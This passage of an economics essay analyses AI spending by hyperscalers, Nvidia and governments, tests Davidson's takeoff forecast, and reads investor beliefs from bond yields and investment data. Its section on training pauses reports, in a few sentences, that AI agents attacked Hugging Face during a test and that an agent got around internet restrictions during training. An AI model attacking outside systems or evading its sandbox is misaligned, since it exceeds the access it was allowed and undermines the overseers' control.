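| Nvidia, October 2026 | $390 billion | Supplies and manufacturing capacity |

Alphabet's figures come from Fitzgerald, and Nvidia's come from Tom's Hardware. The figure for leases is an estimate by the credit-rating agency Moody's, quoted in om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). According to that article, the leases exceed all the debt on the same companies' balance sheets. Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in one quarter.

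The clearest dates come from Nvidia's supply commitments, which rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributes the latest rise mainly to multi-year memory contracts and expects to take delivery of $203 billion of these supplies in its next fiscal year. The 2026 increase is therefore a sign that Nvidia expects demand to last, and it should give memory makers the firm orders they need before they expand.

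Adding these sums together would count some of the same money more than once. Suppose OpenAI agrees to pay a cloud company $10 billion, the cloud company orders $6 billion of chips from Nvidia to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia orders $1.5 billion of memory for those chips. The three contracts total $17.5 billion, but OpenAI's customers and backers have to provide only $10 billion.

### Public money

Governments announce far more money than they report spending, and few budgets separate AI from other computing. The largest programmes fund chip factories, and several began before ChatGPT was released.

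- In August 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $53 billion for semiconductors. Some $39 billion of that was for subsidies to manufacturers, which the government pays out as companies reach agreed milestones.
- China has run a national semiconductor fund since 2014. Its third round, in May 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.
- The European Commission proposed its own Chips Act in February 2022, aiming for €43 billion of public and private investment. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. It expected most of the €200 billion to come from private investors.
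- In the Gulf, governments act mainly through investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined Stargate in January 2025, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, that May.

Governments funded the chip programmes in response to pandemic shortages and rivalry between the United States and China. The programmes show that governments knew chips mattered, not that they recognised AI's economic value. Programmes aimed at AI itself were concentrated in 2025. That July, for example, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

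Government spending is small compared with private spending. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the four hyperscalers spend as much as the entire $39 billion American manufacturing subsidy in about 17 days, and as much as the defence contracts, worth at most $800 million, in about eight hours. Leaving governments out would barely change total spending up to 2026, though their decisions on exports and power lines still affect what companies can build.

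### When each group sped up

| Group and measure | Before ChatGPT | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers, capital expenditure | about 30% a year | Flat, then 62% | 66% | about 75% (planned) | One break, then a steady climb |
| Nvidia, data-centre revenue | about 30% a year for the AI chip market | 217%, then 143% | about 60% | 110% | Two surges |
| Smaller clouds and other firms, purchases from Nvidia | Not available | Not available | Not available | 195% | Probably a later step |
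| OpenAI, annualised revenue | Very little revenue | $6 billion by 2024 | More than tripled | Doubled by August | Steep climb |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | Very little revenue | Rising from a low base | Rising | Tripled in one quarter | Step in early 2026 |
| Governments, announced programmes | Large chip subsidies | Larger Chinese fund | AI programmes | No comparable new total | Several small steps |

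The 30% figure for the AI chip market is Davidson's. The capital expenditure row fits a one-switch model quite well, because growth changed once and then stayed at the new rate. The other rows did not change at the same time. Nvidia's first surge came before total capital expenditure rose, and its second came when smaller buyers joined. No private spending series has a break in early 2025, although the list of announcements makes that period look important.

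### Testing Davidson's forecast

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson made a checkable prediction about the years before recognition. He put the AI chip market at "probably ~$20 billion", growing at about 30% a year, and cited extrapolations of 15-fold growth by 2030, which is almost exactly what nine years of continuous growth at 30% gives (e^2.7 ≈ 15). This implies a market of about $300 billion in 2030.

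It reached that level about four years early. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $107.6 billion in the next quarter. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres provide 93% of that, as they did in the latest quarter, Nvidia will have sold about $318 billion to them in nine months. Networking equipment accounts for 15% to 20% of these sales, so Nvidia's chips alone would come to somewhat less than $300 billion, not counting other chip makers' sales.

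#### Was the baseline too low?

Davidson's forecast starts from a market of $20 billion in 2022 and grows 15-fold by 2030, which at a steady rate gives about $55 billion in 2025. Futurum Research's *Five Layers of the AI Cake* (2026) estimates that data centres spent $205.6 billion that year, with $174.7 billion going on graphics processors and $30.9 billion on other AI accelerators. That is 3.7 times the forecast. If Davidson underestimated the 2022 market, his forecast was too low from the start.

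The 2022 AI chip market would have had to be about $75 billion to explain a miss of that size. Futurum Research puts the entire market for data-centre processors that year, including ordinary ones, at $62 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales, excluding networking, were $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, and Davidson cites an estimate that Nvidia had about 80% of the AI chip market. That implies a market of about $14 billion, so his $20 billion figure was, if anything, slightly high.

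He underestimated the growth rate. The market grew at a continuous rate of about 78% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 30% before and the 22% he expected for the world's spending on chips after recognition. The 22% covers all chips, whereas AI chips can also grow by displacing others on the same production lines, which is largely what has happened. His $20 billion was under 4% of the semiconductor industry's revenue of about $550 billion when he wrote, while AI accelerators in 2025 were equal to about 37% of that $550 billion. AI chip revenue can't grow that much again unless the whole industry gets much bigger.

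Higher prices explain some of the dollar growth. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after an even faster surge in 2023.

#### Could AI automate 6% of tasks?

The other explanation is that recognition came early. Nobody can directly measure whether AI has passed Davidson's 6% threshold, but his estimates of effective compute give a rough date for when it would.

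On his original curve, 1% of tasks takes about 10³⁰ effective FLOP and 20% takes 10³². If the share rises evenly with FLOP between those points, with both on logarithmic scales, 6% takes about 1.6 × 10³¹. The best systems of late 2024 used about 10²⁷. With twelvefold growth each year, AI would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁹ by late 2026, about 110 times too little. It would pass the 6% threshold around late 2028.

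The 2025 update to Davidson's model lowered the requirement for full automation 5,000-fold. If every point on the curve falls by the same factor, automating 6% of tasks takes about 3 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and AI passed that threshold around the middle of 2025. Even the 3% threshold in Davidson's footnote gives a date in late 2024.

Nvidia's sales tripled in 2023, before all of these dates. The people spending this money were responding either to much weaker AI than the model assumes or to what they expected AI to become. The second explanation fits the timing better, since ChatGPT in 2022 could automate very little work reliably but made it much easier to imagine systems that could. Lowering the one-switch model's threshold to 1% or less would make it fit 2023, but the threshold would then no longer be based on any estimate of when AI's value becomes obvious.

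Revenue doesn't show how much AI could automate by late 2026. Davidson estimates that AI at the 6% threshold is worth about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion to $135 billion, about 4% of that. Their revenue may be a small part of the value AI could already create, because customers keep most of it and take years to reorganise their work. Alternatively, AI may be able to automate much less than 6%.

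Davidson might also answer that recognition still hasn't happened, since he expected it to lead to spending in the trillions, which the world hasn't quite reached. Growth before recognition would then have been more than twice as fast as he assumed, and another acceleration may be to come. But spending on AI chips could hardly grow much faster than 78% a year for long, so a switch after 2026 would change little in that part of the model.

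### How shortages can hide a sudden change

Limited supply could also explain the steady climb in capital expenditure. If every buyer decided one day in 2023 to spend four times as much on AI, but suppliers could raise output by only 70% a year, spending would take about 2.6 years (ln 4 ÷ ln 1.7) to reach the new level. It would grow by 70% a year throughout that time, just as it would if buyers had gradually become more enthusiastic.

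Supply has been short. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025, but there were enough processors. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan because suppliers were late with capacity, although its demand had not changed. Electricity supply is even harder to expand quickly.

Prices help distinguish the two explanations, because buyers should bid up chip prices when they want many more chips than are available. Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions reports of a widespread shortage of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023. Its central estimates for the average price of the H100 and its successor, the H200, fall from about $30,700 in 2023 to $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025. This suggests that a severe shortage in 2023 eased afterwards. The evidence is imperfect, since Nvidia may hold prices down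 to keep its customers loyal, and older chips lose value as newer ones arrive. Still, the falling prices make it unlikely that every buyer in 2025 was waiting for several times as many chips as it got.

The shortage seems to have returned in 2026. Nvidia's revenue growth almost doubled, from about 60% a year to 110%, while Epoch AI's estimate of growth in computing power sold stayed at about 2.5-fold a year. Buyers were therefore probably getting less extra computing power for each extra dollar than in 2025. The rush to sign memory contracts and Anthropic's account of demand outrunning its capacity also suggest a shortage.

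Orders are a better record of demand than spending, because a company can sign a contract long before a supplier can deliver. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers more than tripled during 2026. If buyers had all changed their minds about AI in 2023 and then waited for supply, those commitments should have jumped in 2023 and levelled off. They measure demand only indirectly, because they are not orders from Nvidia's customers. On this evidence, demand rose at least twice, after ChatGPT and again in 2026, and shortages smoothed both rises in the spending totals.

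Shortages can also make chip makers seem slow to recognise AI's value. In a model based only on output, a company that can't expand any faster looks the same as one that doubts the demand. Researchers would need to examine contracts, prices and factory plans to tell the two apart.

### Pauses in training

Factors other than money and chips also limited AI companies in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. It did so after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

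OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

None of this is visible in the spending record. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure and Nvidia's sales both reached record highs in the same quarter. Companies kept spending money they had already committed to data centres, and a developer that pauses training can use its chips to serve customers instead. But the size of the largest training run can't grow while a developer refuses to start a larger one.

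A takeoff model that derives the size of training runs from spending would therefore have been too fast for those weeks, even if it represented recognition well. The error would be small if the pauses stay short. If they became frequent, or if governments required them, the world could have far more computing power than developers were willing to use in a single run. The largest run could then grow very quickly when a long pause ended, even if nobody's view of AI's economic value had changed.

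## What asset prices and investment levels say about investors' beliefs

A company might raise its AI budget because it has become sure of AI's value, or because it is willing to bet more on a payoff it still thinks unlikely. Spending totals alone don't show which. Economists have looked for evidence of these beliefs in interest rates, in bond prices around the release of new AI models, and in how much companies invest relative to their existing capital.

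### Recognition as a probability

Suppose a data centre costs $20 billion and earns nothing unless AI transforms the economy. If AI does, the first data centre returns $400 billion, the second $200 billion, and the nth $400 billion ÷ n. An investor who puts the chance of transformation at 5% builds one, because its expected return is 0.05 × $400 billion = $20 billion, which just covers its cost. An investor who puts the chance at 20% builds four, because the expected return on the fourth is 0.20 × $100 billion = $20 billion.

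Both investors think AI will probably disappoint, yet one spends four times as much as the other. It makes more sense to treat recognition as a probability that rises, because calling either investor "awake" or "asleep" would be misleading.

Equally strong pieces of evidence raise a low probability slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Moving from 5% to 20% takes evidence that is 4.75 times as likely if AI will succeed as if it will fail, because the odds go from 1:19 to 1:4. Further evidence of the same strength takes the investor to 54%, then 85%, then 96%. With one such piece of evidence a year, the investor would want 1, 4, 10, 16 and then 19 data centres, so spending would speed up and then level off without any trigger.

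### The interest-rate argument

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) looked for these beliefs in real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise real rates today.

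A standard formula combines the two effects:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, and so would 2% growth with an 8% yearly risk of extinction.

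Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were nowhere near that high. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either markets combine information well, as the efficient market hypothesis holds, and transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The formula assumes that everyone is certain about growth. If investors are unsure, the effect on interest rates is much smaller. Suppose there is a probability p that within 30 years AI either kills people or makes them so rich that the final payment on a 30-year bond is worthless to them. The bond then loses a fraction p of its value, which raises its yield by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 a year. This is the most that an AI outcome with probability p can raise the yield if growth is otherwise normal.

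| Probability of an extreme outcome | Data centres worth building in the example | Most it can add to a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.17 percentage points |
| 20% | 4 | 0.74 percentage points |
| 50% | 10 | 2.3 percentage points |

Raising the probability investors give transformative AI from 5% to 20% quadruples spending but adds little more than half a percentage point to the yield. Long-term rates can be evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but they are much weaker evidence of whether investors give it a small chance, and a small chance can justify a lot of spending.

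#### What rates have done since

Yields on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, directly measure real interest rates. The 30-year yield was about 1.5% when the essay came out in January 2023. By May 2026 it was 2.7%, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

A rise of 1.2 points is in the direction Chow and colleagues would expect if investors had begun to take AI seriously. For AI to explain all of it, investors would have had to go from ignoring extreme outcomes to giving them a probability of at least 30%. Heavy government borrowing can also raise real rates, while Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report an argument by Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, that higher tariffs were strongly lowering the economy's natural rate of interest. With several forces moving rates in different directions, nobody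 can tell from the total how much AI contributed.

Halperin doesn't seem to treat the rise as confirmation. In March 2026 he discussed why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, according to the description of the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Bond yields around model releases

One way to avoid other influences is to look only at the period around the days when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares yields on US government bonds from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after each of 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. The interest-rate argument predicts that yields will rise if releases make investors expect faster growth, but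 the median yield fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at most maturities.

In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi revised the study, using 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and dropping DeepSeek. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news may have leaked, since outside testers had early access to some of the models.

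To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and counted how often yields moved as much. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the chance of a move this large was 3.9% for the 15-day window and 13% for a 30-day one. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields in time, gave 8% and 15%. These results suggest an effect but fall well short of proving it.

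The results are stronger when the releases are split by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, where the chance of so large a move was 0.7% for the shorter window. The pattern survived the removal of any single release and kept its direction after the removal of any three. These checks matter because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could also have lowered yields.

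#### What the falling yields mean

In the simplest model, with one representative investor, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. The economics blog Marginal Revolution interpreted the 2025 version of the paper this way in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answering the question in the paper's title with an unqualified "No". That version of the paper concluded almost the opposite, that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection to it.

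In the revised study, the simple model implies that each release lowers either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors watched AI improve for three years and concluded that the economy would nearly stop growing. The 2025 version, which used a smaller sample and a different method, estimated that each release lowered the yearly probability by 0.208 points, more than twice the revised figure.

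Several economists have proposed ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

- AI may enrich shareholders while ordinary savers, who buy safe bonds, fear for their wages. In the model behind Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), which reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
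- Rich households save more as they get richer, as in Caballero's model of the AI boom, and some of those savings go into safe bonds.
- Faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with Howard Kung and James Paron, this would let yields fall even as growth expectations rise.

The evidence on government debt counts against the last explanation, that releases made investors less worried about an American default. If they had, insurance against a default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly moved the same way around releases as around random dates. Their data don't distinguish between the other two explanations. Björkegren also found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. None of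 the explanations above obviously predicts that difference.

The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than the formula implies. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues found higher real rates in countries with higher growth, whereas earlier studies, many using shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". It can also mean new kinds of goods, and if the best ones don't exist yet, someone who expects to be rich may still want to save for them.

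Yields also did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the Metaculus date later. Andrews and Farboodi think those releases may have been good news in other ways. Forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. But most of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability has stayed above 95% since then.

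### What investment implies about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter infer beliefs from investment. If managers at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle aren't wasting their shareholders' money, they must expect enough profit to justify what they spend. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI capital would have to become for the spending to break even.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the AI capital that the five companies had before the boom from the $155 billion that the companies invested in 2022. They assume that this investment only replaced capital that had worn out or become obsolete, and that a quarter of AI capital does so each year, so the stock was $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. They then assume that productivity jumped once, before 2024, by a factor B. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the companies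 need B times as much capital as before.

Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to its new size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years:

total investment = $620 billion × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

Wachter and Wachter put the total at $2,452 billion. Solving for B gives

B = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

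so managers are spending as if AI capital had become 2.7 times as productive.

The result depends on spending that has not happened yet. The 2027 figure of $1,090 billion, which makes up 44% of the total, is Wachter and Wachter's estimate from leases, contracts and management statements. If spending in 2027 only matched their $755 billion forecast for 2026, B would be 2.4. They also try slower depreciation, 15% a year, which gives 2.2. These are all large productivity gains, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one input.

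#### Size and probability

In the main calculation, managers respond to a boom that has already happened. The same spending would make sense if no boom had happened and managers only thought a bigger one was possible. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a chance p of a boom of size B in the following year multiplies the desired capital by

[(1 − p) + p × B^(2/3)]^(3/2)

With B = 2.7, a 5% chance raises desired capital by 7% and a 20% chance raises it by 29%. Any combination that makes the whole expression equal 2.7 would explain the companies' actual spending.

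| Probability of a boom in the following year | Size of boom needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 4.9 times |
| 20% | 13.5 times |
| 5% | 87 times |

A manager who is certain of a moderate gain could build the same data centres as one who sees a 20% chance of an enormous gain. Researchers therefore can't use investment data to infer how strongly managers believe in transformative AI unless they already know how large a gain those managers have in mind.

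Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom in each of the following two years, because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. This gives a 25% chance that there is no further boom and AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, a 50% chance that there is one more and AI adds 20%, and a 25% chance that there are two and AI adds 58%. The 5% comes from the spending, but the larger figures depend mostly on the assumption.

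Wachter and Wachter use stock prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of an AI boom after 2030. American shares pay dividends of about 1% of their price, so if shareholders want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by roughly 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of that growth to AI. This seems to credit AI with too much, since companies also buy back their own shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share without any boom.

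#### Bubbles and defensive spending

The inference depends on managers being right on average about what their investments will earn. Wachter and Wachter accept that managers might be wrong, and give the example of the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who didn't come. In that case, 2.7 would still describe what managers believed, but it would be weak evidence about AI.

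Companies may also invest too much because each expects to win the market. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming, for each company in turn, that it alone will survive. The implied gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, which started from a small base. So overconfidence about market share doesn't remove the result.

This test doesn't account for defensive spending, because a sole survivor has no rivals to defend against. Nobody knows how much of the $2,452 billion was defensive, but if a third was, the rest would imply a gain of 1.9 times. Other biases would make the estimate too low. Cautious managers might invest less than the returns justify, and some of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, so the true starting stock is smaller and the implied gain larger.

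### Who holds the beliefs

Different people set bond prices and data-centre budgets. Central banks, pension funds and insurers own many government bonds, often because regulations or pension obligations require them to hold safe assets. A few executives decide how much the big technology companies spend, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Low bond yields could coexist with very large AI budgets simply because the two groups disagree.

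Safe interest rates can stay low even when investors agree that AI could greatly raise growth. Wachter and Wachter's model has a single investor with one set of beliefs. If that investor is fairly averse to risk and AI comes to dominate the economy, expected growth reaches about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because uncertainty about AI makes safe bonds more attractive. While AI is still a small part of the economy and no further boom arrives before 2030, the rise is about 0.2 points. Wachter and Wachter estimate that lower default risk on government debt could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points, enough to hide that smaller rise completely.

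*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower interest rates over the medium term, through demand for safe assets, while raising growth in the long run. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has an incentive to favor arguments for buying bonds. Still, its view shows that an investor can hold government bonds while expecting AI to raise long-run growth.

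Together, the three studies fit partial recognition best. Complete indifference to AI would not explain the reaction of bond yields or the scale of the five companies' investment. Real rates of 2.7% are also too low if most investors confidently expect explosive growth soon. Executives and bond investors could plausibly disagree, but high spending alongside modest interest rates doesn't prove that they do.

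Corporate lending offers a more direct comparison because lenders' money helps to pay for AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that the extra interest companies pay above the government's rate rose significantly around the releases that forecasters found disappointing. It fell slightly around the others, but that change could be due to chance. Lenders would behave this way if they had come to depend on AI's success without sharing in most of its gains.
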